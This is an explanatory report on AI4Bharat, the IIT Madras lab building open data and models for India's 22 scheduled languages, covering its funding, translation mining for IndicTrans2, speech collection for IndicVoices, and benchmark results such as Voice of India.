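# AI4Bharat at IIT Madras: open data and models for Indian languages

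## What is AI4Bharat, and who runs and pays for it?

AI4Bharat is a research lab at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, a public university in Chennai. Bharat is the name for India in Hindi and several other Indian languages. The lab builds free AI resources for Indian languages: text and speech datasets, models for translation, transcription and speech generation, and the software its staff use to prepare data. Its stated mission is to bring AI for these languages level with AI for English.

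Most of AI4Bharat's work concerns the 22 scheduled languages, so called because they are listed in the Eighth Schedule of India's constitution. About 97% of Indians have one of them as a first language, but many smaller languages are not on the list. In *Building an Open Data Infrastructure for Indian Languages* (2022), a planning report for the government, AI4Bharat noted that the 2011 census sorted 1,369 mother tongues into 121 languages. Mitesh Khapra, who leads the lab, said in a Bengaluru talk in September 2024 that, according to the same census, two Indians chosen at random have only a 36% chance of being able to talk to each other. IISc's *Towards transforming the Indian language technology ecosystem* summarises the talk.

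Developers train translation systems and language models on examples, which are scarce for most Indian languages. A large collection of text or speech for training is called a corpus, and a parallel corpus pairs sentences with their translations. A language with little digital text or recorded speech is called low-resource, however many people speak it. In the lecture *AI4Bharat*, Anoop Kunchukuttan (2026), one of the researchers who built the lab, showed students at the Indian university BITS Pilani how far even Hindi lags.

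| Resource | English | Hindi | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 6 million | 150,000 | 40 to 1 |
| Translated sentence pairs | 500 million (with French) | 1.5 million (with English) | 333 to 1 |
| Words and word pieces in text with names marked | 200,000 | 40,000 | 5 to 1 |
| Question-and-answer pairs | 100,000 | 4,600 | 22 to 1 |

The translation figures overstate the gap a little, because the 500 million English–French pairs come from OPUS, a public library of many parallel corpora, while the 1.5 million English–Hindi pairs are a single corpus from IIT Bombay. When AI4Bharat counted the public translation data in May 2022, it found about 11.2 million pairs for Hindi. But 7.3 million of those came from Samanantar, a corpus the lab itself had mined from the web, and another 0.6 million were the output of a translation program. Without those two sets, about 3.3 million pairs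 remain, less than 1% of the French total. Hindi still had the most pairs of the 22 scheduled languages, and the lab found none for nine of them, including Maithili, Santali and Kashmiri.

Test material was also scarce, so the lab builds benchmarks alongside its training data. A benchmark is a fixed test set with a scoring rule, and without one a developer has no good way to compare two systems in Dogri or Bodo. On its website, AI4Bharat calls everything it releases fully open source. The more exact term for its models is "open weights", meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and use them as the licence allows.

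### From rural roads to language

Khapra and Pratyush Kumar, then assistant professors of computer science at IIT Madras, launched AI4Bharat on 10 July 2019 as a platform for applying AI to many kinds of Indian problems, not only language. Some accounts give 2020 as the starting date, but DT Next's *IIT-Madras scientists launch 'AI4Bharat' to boost AI innovation* (2019) reported the launch that day, and Careers360's *IIT Madras Faculty launch Platform to accelerate AI Innovation in India* quotes Kumar advertising a course due to start that August. The later date probably refers to the start of the language work, which IIT Madras (2022) said in July 2022 the team had been doing for two years.

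At the launch, Kumar complained that AI research followed the problems of the West, with self-driving cars, for instance, taking priority over systems that could monitor rural roads. According to OpenGov Asia, the founders wanted to apply AI to farming, health care, smart cities and sustainability. Translation between Indian languages was one of several examples, along with a system that would give farmers real-time information about their crops. Khapra wanted a community of 100 AI experts and 50 specialists from other fields. The two founders also had a start-up, One Fourth Labs, which would train people for the platform through five-month online courses priced from Rs 1,000.

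The language work started small. The early language group's *About Us* page lists volunteers from IIT Madras, One Fourth Labs and a Microsoft search technology centre in India, with Kunchukuttan as a contact beside the two founders. Deccan Herald reported an early release of models and datasets for eleven languages, including Hindi, Tamil, Bengali and Assamese. AI4Bharat later added the other eleven scheduled languages, which had little or no translation data in the 2022 count. By July 2022, IIT Madras no longer mentioned the original scope and described AI4Bharat as an initiative set up to build open-source language AI.

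At that point the university named three leaders: Khapra, an associate professor there; Kumar, who had moved to Microsoft Research and kept an adjunct post at the university; and Kunchukuttan, also a researcher at Microsoft. In 2026 Khapra leads the lab, and its website names no other head. Entrepreneur India's *Five Things to Know About Mitesh Khapra's Work* (2025) described him in the same role when Time magazine put him on its list of influential people in AI. Business Today's *From Hindi to regional accents* (2026) reported that he presented a new speech model in August 2026. Kunchukuttan still lectures under the lab's name, while Kumar is now a co-founder of the company Sarvam AI, according to Business Today (2026). The university's Wadhwani School of Data Science and AI lists AI4Bharat among its research projects.

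### Money and computing

AI4Bharat's best-documented funding comes from Nandan Nilekani, co-founder and chairman of the software company Infosys, and Rohini Nilekani. In July 2022 their organisation, Nilekani Philanthropies, gave Rs 36 crore (360 million rupees), which IIT Madras used to open the Nilekani Centre at AI4Bharat on 28 July. Nandan Nilekani committed a second multi-year grant in June 2025. Business Standard's *Nandan Nilekani commits second multi-year grant to AI4Bharat at IIT Madras* gave no amount, but Inc42's *Nandan Nilekani Commits Second Grant To AI4Bharat* put the total for both grants at Rs 70 crore, which implies about Rs 34 crore for the second. The EkStep Foundation, which Nandan Nilekani founded, also supports the Centre, and EkStep's Vivek Raghavan became the Centre's mentor when it opened.

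The Indian government pays for a large part of the data collection through Bhashini, the language translation platform it launched in July 2022 under its information technology ministry. AI4Bharat serves as Bhashini's Data Management Unit, whose job is to supply shared data for all 22 languages. Other groups in the programme use this data for particular tasks. LDC-IL's *Bhashini*, an account from the government's Linguistic Data Consortium for Indian Languages, lists separate consortia for speech, translation and the reading of printed text. The lab acknowledges the grants without stating their size, but its targets give some idea of the scale. In 2024, AI4Bharat's *Building AI for India!* described a plan, supported by the ministry's grants, to gather 15,000 hours of transcribed speech from more than 400 districts and produce 2.2 million translation pairs.

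The state also provides computing power by letting the lab train models on ParamSiddhi, a supercomputer at the government's Centre for Development of Advanced Computing in Pune. Microsoft, Google and Nvidia give the lab computing credits and research grants, but these amounts aren't on its website either.

In September 2026 Bodhan AI, a centre for AI in education that IIT Madras incubated, released four models for Indian languages in partnership with AI4Bharat. Deccan Chronicle's *IIT Madras' CoE Rolls Out Four AI Models for Indian Languages* (2026) reported that Bodhan AI trained them with Nvidia's open models and software, and made the speech recogniser by further training an existing Nvidia model. Bodhan AI and Nvidia plan to work together on datasets, training methods and evaluations for later models, and AI4Bharat will contribute its expertise.

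AI4Bharat is therefore roughly a public university lab with mixed funding. Only the two Nilekani grants are philanthropic. The university is public, the state owns the supercomputer, and Bhashini pays for the translators. The largest source of funding can't be identified without totals for the government and company contributions. The private and public money is also hard to separate. Nandan Nilekani said at the opening of the Centre that the lab's work was fully aligned with Bhashini's goals, and the lab's website describes the Centre as an aid to Bhashini.

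The lab's independence became a more practical question in August 2026, when AI4Bharat and its partner Josh Talks AI launched Voice of India, a platform that tests AI systems on Indian languages, accents and conditions. Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026), a news agency report, described the platform as independent. That is fair in the sense that no company owns the lab, but Microsoft, Google and Nvidia all support it and make AI systems of the kinds the platform covers. AI4Bharat builds such systems too, so if it entered its own models, it would be scoring them against competitors. These ties aren't evidence that a sponsor has influenced a result, but they are a reason to publish the sponsors' names next to the scores.

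### Translators, students and Shoonya

Much of the work is manual. In its May 2022 plan, AI4Bharat estimated that its data unit would need more than 250,000 hours of human effort, or about 125 people working full time for a year. It planned to have five junior and two senior language experts on its payroll for each of the 22 languages, 154 people in total. By 2024 it had more than 100 in-house translators. According to its team page, Bhashini funds the language experts.

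For some languages the lab had to find other partners. It planned to work with Kashmir University on Kashmiri and Urdu, with Goa University on Konkani, and with non-profit groups or individuals on eight others. For example, a community society would help with Santali speech, and the Pragyam Foundation with Assamese, Bodo and Nepali. Commercial agencies would record speakers of eleven larger languages across many districts, and a professional studio would hire voice artists for speech synthesis. The lab acknowledged that it might not find people able to translate from English into Dogri, or a varied enough set of Santali speakers.

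Students and engineers do the research and build the software. The website for the lab's launch at IIT Madras on 28 July 2022 advertised one-year residencies for recent graduates, one-semester internships for current students and long-term posts for software developers. The team page also lists visiting researchers, an operations team and "data leads", who oversee the datasets.

These people share a tool called Shoonya, which the lab built and released as open source. Most language data goes through several people. One may collect a sentence, a second check it for offensive content, a third translate it and a fourth read it aloud for a recording. The links between these steps are easily lost in spreadsheets or separate programs. Shoonya keeps them in one dataset and records the project and person behind each entry. A researcher can then trace a faulty translation to its origin or, for example,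 select only the legal sentences longer than ten words.

*Shoonya* (Aparna and Sethi, 2024) describes how a translation is made and checked. Staff first check the source sentences and keep only those that are clean and grammatical. A translator then translates each one, using a glossary and a typing aid that converts Roman letters into Indian scripts. A reviewer checks the result and a "superchecker" checks it again, and either can reject it. The Shoonya tool keeps all three people's versions but marks only one as correct, and that version goes back into the dataset. Managers can see how many tasks each person has finished and how often a task has failed a check. The government's AI repository, AIKosh, now offers Shoonya to other organisations.

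To save time, Shoonya can fill in a first draft from the lab's own translation and speech models, which a person then corrects. AI4Bharat acknowledged in its 2022 report that people who edit a machine's draft may leave patterns typical of the machine's output in the text. This is tolerable in training data, given the time saved, but it would do more harm in a benchmark, because a test set made by correcting one model's output would favour that model. The specifications the data unit drew up for Bhashini, which LDC-IL reproduces, therefore bar translators from using any machine output when they write test sentences. For training data, they recommend showing the translator drafts from several systems instead of one.

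The same specifications recommend that translators with at least 15 years' experience review every batch of 10,000 translated sentences. The organiser of this review would be separate from both the data unit and the research groups. The translators would check a random 10% of training data but every sentence of a benchmark. If they changed 10% or more of the words, the batch would go back for rework.

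## How did AI4Bharat build text data, language models and translation for 22 languages?

AI4Bharat started by collecting raw text because it could use the text to build translation pairs, test material and language models. In 2020 it released IndicCorp, a corpus of 8.8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 11 Indian languages and Indian English, mostly from news sites. The lab trained IndicBERT, a compact encoder model, on this corpus.

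An encoder turns each token of a sentence into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. It learns to do this by guessing tokens that the developers have hidden. Encoders don't write text. A developer adds a small extra layer and trains it for a particular job, such as sorting articles by topic or picking out people's names.

IndicCorp v2, a corpus of 20.9 billion tokens in 24 languages, and the language model IndicBERT v2 followed in December 2022. The lab tested the new model on IndicXTREME, its own set of nine language-understanding tasks in 20 languages. According to AI4Bharat, the model scored two points above a strong baseline on average. That's a small gain, though the second version covers twice as many languages as the first.

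Models that write text need far more training data, so the lab released Sangraha in March 2024. It keeps whole documents instead of single sentences and adds text from scanned PDFs and audio. AI4Bharat's dataset catalogue lists its size as 251 billion tokens, while Kunchukuttan gave 100 billion in his January 2026 lecture. Synthetic text probably explains the gap, because the catalogue's total includes "large scale translations", whereas Kunchukuttan listed the 100 billion tokens under raw corpora and presented "Sangraha Synthetic" separately. The lab made the synthetic text with its own programs, one that translates English text and one that rewrites Indian-language text in Roman letters. If this explanation is right, about 150 billion tokens, or 60% of Sangraha, are synthetic.

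The lab also released Airavata, a Hindi model that follows instructions, in January 2024. It has 7 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The lab built it by tuning an existing Hindi model, OpenHathi, on sample instructions and answers, many of which the lab had translated from English. In 2025, the lab published MILU, a set of multiple-choice questions in eight subject areas for comparing language models from any developer. It covers 11 Indian languages, half the number on the constitution's list.

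### Finding 230 million sentence pairs

In May 2023 the lab released IndicTrans2, the first translation model for all 22 of India's scheduled languages. At the time, Google Translate and NLLB, Meta's open-weights model for 200 languages, each covered 19 of them, and Microsoft's service covered 16. The lab's earlier model covered 11 and was trained on the 49.7 million sentence pairs in Samanantar.

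*IndicTrans2* (Gala, Chitale and colleagues, 2023) describes how the lab assembled a much larger parallel corpus, the Bharat Parallel Corpus Collection (BPCC). It holds about 230 million pairs of English and Indian-language sentences, of which 126 million were new. The lab found nearly all of the new pairs by searching for sentences with the same meaning, even when nobody had published them as translations of each other.

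Given a sentence from a Hindi news site, for example, a program first checks that it is in Hindi, has between 4 and 40 words, contains nothing from a list of offensive words, and isn't a duplicate. Google's LaBSE model then converts the sentence into an embedding, a vector of 768 numbers. LaBSE gives sentences with similar meanings similar embeddings whatever their language, so the Hindi sentence's embedding should be close to that of its English equivalent.

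The lab had 429 million English sentences to search. Their full vectors would take up about 1.3 terabytes at the usual four bytes per number, so the lab compressed each vector to 64 one-byte values, which reduced the total to about 27 gigabytes. It also divided the collection into five parts and grouped the vectors in each part into 100,000 clusters. For each Hindi sentence, the program searches only the 1,024 closest clusters for the nearest English sentence.

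Compression distorts the similarity scores but largely preserves their order, so the program uses the full 768-number vectors to score each match it finds. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A score of 1 means they point in the same direction, and 0 means they have nothing in common. The program discards matches that score below 0.80 and keeps the best remaining match from the five parts.

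Most sentences had no English match. Of 473.2 million Hindi sentences, the lab matched 27.1 million, or 5.7%. A low rate is expected because most Hindi writing has no English version in the collection. The rate also varied widely between languages, with about 17% of sentences matched for Marathi and under 1% for Urdu.

The threshold is only as reliable as LaBSE's scores for similarity in meaning. Gala and colleagues compared these scores with human ratings of sentence pairs and found an average correlation of 0.47 across 11 languages, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.56 for Hindi but only 0.11 for Odia. LASER3, the model Meta had used to mine its data, did worse, averaging 0.31.

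A second search used websites that publish the same document in several languages, such as government press releases, university courses and the prime minister's radio talks. The program only had to compare sentences within matching documents, so it could use a stricter test. A pair's cosine had to be at least 1.06 times the average cosine between each sentence and its four nearest neighbours, which rules out vague sentences that resemble many others. The search added about 4.4 million pairs on subjects such as law, religion and education.

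The lab also applied the 0.80 threshold to parallel data that others had already mined. A public re-creation of Meta's NLLB data shrank from 448 million pairs to about 85 million, and Samanantar from 49.7 million to 19.4 million, leaving 104 million pairs in total. Gala and colleagues report a fall from 448 million to 104 million, but the starting figure seems to leave out Samanantar, which would make the actual cut slightly larger.

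### Languages the web could not supply

Mining worked for only 12 languages, because the others had too little text online and nobody knew how reliable the embeddings were for them. Some of the existing data was also poor. Filtering kept only about 62,000 of the 4.4 million mined pairs for Maithili. It also removed most of the pairs for Santali, and human checks confirmed that most of the Santali data was noise.

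The lab therefore paid people to translate. Using Shoonya, its translators produced 644,000 sentence pairs from English Wikipedia, and saw each sentence alongside its neighbours for context. They added 140,000 everyday sentences typical of payment apps, food delivery and government services. These translations were the only training data for Dogri, which had 24,160 pairs compared with 39.1 million for Hindi.

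A model can learn a language from so few examples only if it can also learn from related languages, and different scripts make this harder. In the lab's sample translations of a line from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the word for "human beings" is *manushya* in Hindi and Odia, *manushyo* in Gujarati and *manushyaru* in Kannada. The four written words have no characters in common, because each language has its own script. Most of these scripts descend from Brahmi and correspond closely letter by letter, so simple rules can rewrite them in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, before training. Similar rules then convert the output back to the proper script. Santali, Manipuri, and the languages in Perso-Arabic script keep their own writing systems.

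### Training the model

IndicTrans2 consists of two models with 1.1 billion parameters each, one translating from English and the other into English. Each has an encoder that processes the source sentence and a decoder that generates the translation token by token. The lab first trained them on all 230 million pairs, then tuned them only on human translations.

The lab used these first versions to make more training data through back-translation. To improve translation from Hindi into English, for example, it takes an English sentence, has a model translate it into Hindi, and trains the new model to translate the Hindi back into English. The Hindi may be clumsy, but the English that the model learns to produce was written by a person. The lab marks each synthetic pair so that the model can distinguish it from real data. It did this with about 400 million English sentences, and translation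 into English improved.

The same method failed in the other direction. The lab translated about 400 million Indian-language sentences into English but saw no gain when it retrained the model that translates from English. Gala and colleagues suspect this was because much of the text was news, which the model had already seen plenty of, and because the text was spread too thinly over many languages. They then reversed the first synthetic set, using the real English as input and translations by an earlier version of the model as the output to learn. This helped slightly, and they released the resulting model. They finished training the models for both directions with another round of tuning on human translations.

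To translate between two Indian languages, a user can run one model to translate into English and another to translate from English into the target language. The lab later built a single model that translates directly in all 462 directions, which needs half the computation but scores about one point lower. For people without powerful hardware, it also made versions of the main models with 211 million parameters, a fifth of the original size, which score less than one point lower on average.

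### How good were the translations?

No existing benchmark covered all 22 scheduled languages, so the lab created IN22, a set of 2,527 English sentences that people translated into each language. One part, IN22-Gen, contains 1,024 written sentences, half from Wikipedia and half from other sources, mainly PDFs that web crawlers can't easily reach. The other 1,503 sentences come from everyday conversations. To catch translators who had secretly used machine translation, the lab compared their work with the output of several translation systems. If one system's output matched the human text much more closely than the others did, a new translator redid the work.

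The main measure was chrF++, which compares a machine translation with a human one. It counts matching words, word pairs and runs of one to six characters. P is the average percentage of the machine's runs that appear in the human version, and R is the average percentage of the human version's runs that appear in the machine's. The score is 5PR ÷ (4P + R), which gives more weight to R. If P is 60 and R is 50, the score is about 52 out of 100. Counting characters suits Indian languages because a word with the right stem and the wrong ending still gets partial credit. But a good translation that uses different words can score badly.

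From English, IndicTrans2 beat all three main rivals on IN22-Gen. The table compares each rival with IndicTrans2 on the languages that both support.

| Rival system | Languages compared | Rival's average | IndicTrans2, same languages | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB (54 billion parameters) | 17 | 45.1 | 49.2 | 4.1 |
| Google Translate | 18 | 46.8 | 50.6 | 3.8 |
| Microsoft | 15 | 49.6 | 51.3 | 1.7 |

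Gala and colleagues report Google's gap as 4.2 points, but their scores for the 18 languages give 3.8. Their plain averages are also misleading, because a system can raise its average by not supporting difficult languages. They list IndicTrans2 at 48.6, below Microsoft's 49.6, but the IndicTrans2 average includes Santali (33.4), Sindhi (36.6) and other hard languages that the Microsoft tests left out.

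IndicTrans2 made its largest gains in languages with little data. It scored 57.8 in Dogri against Google's 47.8, but led by only 56.7 to 54.6 in Hindi. Microsoft was ahead in Odia and Urdu, and Google was ahead in Punjabi. When translating into English, IndicTrans2 was roughly level with the best systems, 0.7 points ahead of NLLB and 1.1 ahead of Google.

The lead was much smaller on FLORES-200, a test set from Meta with more general content. From English, it fell to 2.3 points over NLLB, 0.3 over Google and 0.2 over Microsoft. Into English, Google was half a point ahead. The difference may be partly because IN22 has more Indian subject matter, which the lab wanted to measure. It may also be because the lab commissioned both the test translations and those used for the final tuning, so its model could have learned their style. Given both tests, it is safer to say that the model was level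 with the best commercial systems of 2023 in the larger languages and clearly better in several small ones. The lab also had people rate translations, but only for 100 of the sentences.

The experiments give stronger evidence for the value of clean data. Gala and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models for 11 languages, one on 384 million unfiltered pairs and the other on the 94 million that passed the 0.80 threshold. On FLORES-200, the model trained on a quarter of the data scored 1.7 points higher when translating from English and slightly higher when translating into English. Even Odia gained 3.5 points from English, although LaBSE's scores agreed only weakly with human ratings. Tuning on human translations added 2.1 points from English and 1.0 into English, averaged over three test sets.

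### Licence and standing in 2026

The MIT licence lets anyone use, change or sell IndicTrans2. The licence for Meta's NLLB forbids commercial use, so an Indian start-up could build a paid product on IndicTrans2 but not on NLLB. NLLB's largest version is also about 50 times the size of one IndicTrans2 model and much more expensive to run. IndicTrans2's training data is almost as open as the model. AI4Bharat waives its own rights in the mined pairs and asks only for credit when people use its new human translations or IN22. The waiver doesn't cover rights held by the websites the sentences came from.

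The lab collected Google's and Microsoft's translations for its comparisons on 10 May 2023, so the scores don't measure those systems' current versions or today's large language models. IndicTrans2 has probably lost its lead in languages such as Hindi and Bengali, where newer models have plenty of text to learn from, but it's harder to guess whether it still leads in Dogri or Santali.

The lab has since moved on to other designs. AI4Bharat worked with Sarvam AI on Sarvam-Translate, released in June 2025. It covers the same 22 languages but is built on Gemma 3, a general language model from Google, and translates whole documents in various formats. IndicTrans2 was trained on separate sentences with a limit of 256 tokens, though its page in the government repository AIKosh, titled *AIBharat*, now gives a limit of 2,048. The lab's partnership with Bodhan AI produced another translation model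 in September 2026.

IndicTrans2 is still useful as a small, free model that people can run on their own machines, and its data may stay useful for longer than the model. *BhashaSutra* (Kumar, Raj and Saha, 2026), a survey of more than 200 Indian-language datasets, cites IndicTrans2 as a source of parallel text for all 22 languages but doesn't rank the resources by quality.

### The trouble with translated text

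Much of this work depends on text originally written in English. Translated writing tends to keep the word order and phrasing of the original, an effect linguists call translationese. It also keeps the original's subject matter, so a Hindi model trained on translated American web pages may answer questions about American life much better than questions about a village council.

In *Chitrakshara*, a paper on models that handle images and text, Khan, Faraz and colleagues (2026) argue that datasets translated from English miss cultural nuance and linguistic diversity. Their team at the Indian company Krutrim AI instead collected 30 billion tokens, with images, from web pages written in 11 Indian languages.

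The objection applies to several parts of AI4Bharat's work. Its translators worked from English sentences, and it translated English examples to tune Airavata. If the estimate above is right, most of Sangraha is synthetic. Mined text can also be translated, and Kunchukuttan lists machine-translated web pages among the difficulties of collecting raw text. The objection extends to the tests, because when IN22 measures translation from Hindi into English, the Hindi input is a translation, which may be easier to turn back into English than ordinary Hindi. Gala and colleagues acknowledged this and said they were preparing test sets that start from Indian-language originals.

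Kunchukuttan says that English has far more recorded knowledge than any other language, and that translating it is a quick way to close some of the gap. He suggests translating Wikipedia and FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and says this needs better translation tools that preserve context and formatting. The lab also tries to add Indian content directly by scanning regional books and documents, collecting prompts from volunteers, and having language models generate conversations based on Wikipedia articles about India. The conversations are only a partial remedy, because the lab generates them in English and then translates them.

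This answer is fairly convincing for factual material. A chemistry lesson loses little in translation, and a student who reads only Odia is better off with a stiff translation than with nothing. The answer is weaker for everyday speech, humour and local custom, which English sources mostly don't contain. Hindi has enough original text for developers to choose between it and translations. *Chitrakshara* includes 14.9 billion tokens of Hindi, but only 93 million of Assamese and none of Dogri or Santali. For those last two languages, the realistic alternative to translated text is to pay people to write or record something new.

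## How does AI4Bharat collect speech, and how well does its speech recognition work?

Speech recognition systems turn recorded speech into text, and developers train them mainly on recordings paired with transcripts. AI4Bharat gathers existing audio and pays people across India to record new speech.

### Gathering existing recordings

Shrutilipi, released in August 2022, comes from All India Radio news bulletins in 12 languages. The broadcaster's website had both audio and text, so the lab's software only had to match each sentence to its audio. According to AI4Bharat's catalogue, this produced over 6,400 hours of transcribed speech. AI4Bharat acknowledges on its *Shrutilipi* page that it owns none of the underlying material, and it waives only its own rights in the collection. The larger drawback is that newsreaders speak formally and from a script, so their recordings are poor training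 data for recognising speech such as a farmer's on a bad phone line.

MahaDhwani is far larger, with 279,000 hours of audio in 22 languages, but it has no transcripts. Developers can pretrain a model on the sound alone, so that it learns the patterns of speech before it sees any text. The lab released a model of this kind in December 2024 (*Anuvani-LID*, 2026). Developers can also have an existing recogniser write rough transcripts and train a new model on those. Bhogale, Javed and colleagues did this with 200,000 hours of MahaDhwani and an existing model called Canary (*Towards Orthographically-Informed Evaluation of Speech Recognition Systems for Indian Languages*, 2026). On the lab's own test recordings, the resulting model made fewer errors than the lab's published recogniser in all 11 languages that the paper lists separately.

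### Recording people in the field

For Kathbath, released in 2023, 1,218 people in 203 districts recorded 1,684 hours of speech in 12 languages by reading sentences aloud. IndicVoices, the lab's main speech project, was meant to capture how people actually talk.

*INDICVOICES* (Javed, Nawale and colleagues, 2024) describes 7,348 hours of speech from 16,237 speakers in 145 districts, covering all 22 scheduled languages. Unscripted answers made up 74% of the speech, two-person conversations 17%, and reading aloud 9%. The collection has since grown to 23,700 hours from 51,000 speakers in more than 400 districts, according to AIKosh's *IndicVoices* listing, updated in December 2025.

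The lab recruits by district because accents and vocabulary vary within a language. One or two well-connected local people spread the word, and five to seven coordinators, about half of them women, sit with the participants. At least 15% of speakers must come from each of four age groups and each of four levels of education, and at least 10% each from manual workers, office workers and the unemployed. A session takes one to four hours and must produce at least 20 minutes of speech, and the lab pays each participant half a day's local wage. Recording more people for less time each would have added variety, but Javed and colleagues calculated that it would have increased the budget four or five times, because the lab would still owe each person half a day's pay.

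Getting people to talk was harder than expected. In the first trial, in the southern city of Madurai, many people suspected fraud when coordinators asked for personal details. Vague prompts such as "talk about politics" produced little, so the lab worked with journalists and linguists to write about 2,500 specific questions. Even then, nearly everyone in Madurai asked to describe a tourist attraction chose the same temple, so the lab added hints to encourage other answers. Participants see the tasks in an app on their own phones. They read out a few sentences, give commands for payments or grocery orders, and answer questions on subjects they have chosen. For conversations, the lab connects two people by telephone and gives them roles, such as a customer and a shopkeeper haggling over vegetables. AI4Bharat's *IndicVoices* (2025), an account of the fieldwork, reports that a scenario about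 hailing a cab meant nothing to villagers in West Bengal, so the lab changed it to arranging transport for cattle or grain.

Coordinators check each recording on the spot, and then a team at the lab listens to every file. The team found that some coordinators had written out answers for participants to read, and that some people had recorded under several identities. The lab therefore began asking participants for a short video to confirm their age and gender. Women who didn't want to be filmed could speak to a female checker on a live call instead. The checkers eventually used 23 categories of error.

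Before transcription, software cuts the audio at pauses into segments of about nine seconds. Transcribers then write two transcripts of each segment. For example, many Hindi speakers pronounce *mujhe* ("to me") as *muje*. The first transcript keeps *muje*, which is useful for matching text to sound, and the second uses the dictionary spelling, which other software needs. About 700 transcribers work on this in Shoonya, with two rounds of review.

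The lab records a language only in districts where most people speak it, so it largely misses speakers who have moved elsewhere, which matters for the test results below.

### VAANI, a broader collection

The Indian Institute of Science (IISc) in Bengaluru built VAANI with Google, starting from places instead of a list of languages. It asked people in 165 districts to speak as they would at home. *VAANI* (Pulikodan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports 31,255 hours of speech from 158,441 speakers in 105 languages. Each speaker saw a picture and said whatever came to mind, a method that works for people who can't read and for languages with no script.

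VAANI is broad, but only 2,043 hours of its audio, or 6.5%, have transcripts. When IndicVoices had 12,000 hours, 3,200 of them, or about 27%, were transcribed. VAANI's audio is also concentrated in a few big languages. When IISc trained a recogniser for 65 languages and dialects on VAANI and other public data, 24 of them had less than an hour of transcribed speech each. VAANI is the better resource for languages outside the constitution's list, but IndicVoices is probably still better for the 22 on it.

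### IndicConformer and synthetic voices

IndicConformer is the lab's speech recognition model for all 22 languages. AI4Bharat released it in September 2024 under the same MIT licence as IndicTrans2, according to the lab's *IndicConformer* (2024) page. The main version has 600 million parameters, and AI4Bharat also offers models for single languages.

A conformer uses convolution to pick out local patterns in the sound, such as the burst at the start of a "p", and attention to relate parts of the recording that are further apart. A decoder then turns the result into text. Users can choose a simple decoder that labels each slice of sound separately, or one that also uses the text it has already produced. They must also specify the language of the recording, which is awkward in India, where people switch languages mid-sentence.

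For the reverse task, text-to-speech, the lab released IndicVoices-R. AIKosh's *IndicVoices-R* listing describes over 1,700 hours of spontaneous speech from more than 10,000 speakers in 22 languages, with the background noise removed. Text-to-speech models need cleaner recordings than recognisers do, because they may reproduce any noise in their training data. The listed licence is stricter than the one for IndicVoices because it forbids sharing altered versions.

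### Counting errors

The standard measure of speech recognition accuracy is word error rate. A program lines up the system's text with a correct transcript and counts the wrong words (S), missing words (D) and extra words (I). If the correct transcript has N words, the rate is 100 × (S + D + I) ÷ N. Lower is better, and a system that adds enough extra words can score above 100%.

If a system writes "login" in the ten-word sentence "Please log in to the bank account before nine tonight", the program counts one wrong word and one missing word. Those two errors give an error rate of 20%, although few readers would call "login" a mistake.

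Indian languages have many such cases. English loanwords often have no settled spelling in Indian scripts, and writers may join or split compound words. Bhogale, Javed and colleagues had experienced transcribers correct a model's output, then compared the corrected text with the original human transcripts. The two differed by 20.4% on average, although people had approved both.

They address this by accepting several answers. A language model suggests valid alternatives for each word or phrase, and native speakers remove the bad ones and add any that are missing. The scoring program then uses whichever combination gives the fewest errors, so it doesn't count "login" as an error. The effect can be large. In Tamil, the error rate fell from 30.1% to 19.8% for IndicConformer and from 44.4% to 21.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. IndicConformer's lead shrank from 14.3 points to 1.7, so most of it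 had come from spelling differences.

### The Voice of India results

*Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir et al., 2026) compared 14 systems in April 2026 using this more tolerant score. AI4Bharat researchers built the benchmark with Josh Talks, and it shares its name with the wider testing platform the two launched in August. The benchmark contains 536 hours of unscripted telephone conversation from 36,691 speakers in 15 languages. The sample follows the 2011 census, so populous regions count for more.

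The table gives error rates for IndicConformer, Gemini 3 Pro and Sarvam Audio. Sarvam Audio is made by Sarvam AI, which AI4Bharat's Pratyush Kumar co-founded. The last column shows IndicConformer's rank among all the systems tested in that language.

| Language | IndicConformer | Sarvam Audio | Gemini 3 Pro | IndicConformer's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assamese | 14.3 | 12.7 | 20.1 | 2 |
| Bengali | 10.7 | 6.1 | 8.5 | 6 |
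| Bhojpuri | 35.4 | 20.9 | 18.4 | 8 |
| Chhattisgarhi | 31.6 | 17.6 | 17.2 | 8 |
| Gujarati | 18.0 | 12.8 | 15.8 | 5 |
| Hindi | 8.2 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 6 |
| Kannada | 21.4 | 16.3 | 19.9 | 6 |
| Maithili | 24.7 | 24.8 | 25.6 | 1 |
| Malayalam | 26.0 | 18.9 | 21.7 | 5 |
| Marathi | 13.1 | 9.4 | 10.7 | 6 |
| Odia | 14.4 | 14.0 | 20.9 | 2 |
| Punjabi | 14.9 | 11.2 | 14.4 | 4 |
| Tamil | 19.9 | 14.2 | 15.7 | 5 (tied) |
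| Telugu | 23.7 | 18.2 | 21.9 | 6 |
| Urdu | 8.1 | 7.0 | 9.1 | 2 |
| Plain average | 19.0 | 13.9 | 16.4 | |

Bhogale and colleagues write that Sarvam Audio has the lowest error rate in 13 languages, but in their scores it is lowest in 12, including a tie in Malayalam with Saarika 2.5, another Sarvam model. Gemini 3 Pro leads in Bhojpuri and Chhattisgarhi, and IndicConformer leads in Maithili by a tenth of a point. IndicConformer beat both of Meta's models, the only other systems with open weights, in every language except Bhojpuri and Chhattisgarhi.

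Those two aren't scheduled languages, and IndicConformer has no setting for either. The researchers used Hindi as the fallback in such cases, so the poor scores partly reflect a decision about which languages to support. The lab knew of the gap, because in 2025 it published a test set of Bhojpuri spoken by rural women. The Maithili results are more worrying, because Maithili is a scheduled language and still no system got its error rate below 24.7%. Bhogale and colleagues treat 20% as a rough limit for practical use.

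Error rates also varied by location. Averaged over the four systems that cover all 15 languages, they ranged from about 4% in Nainital, in the Himalayan foothills, to 44% in Mannarakkat, in Kerala. Most districts in the Hindi-speaking north were below 10%. Migrants had the highest error rates, at 55% to 65% for Chhattisgarhi speakers living in Tamil Nadu, so a voice service that works in someone's home village may be useless where they have gone to find work. Recording languages only in their home districts, as IndicVoices does, is unlikely to fix this.

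### Did the benchmark favour the lab's own model?

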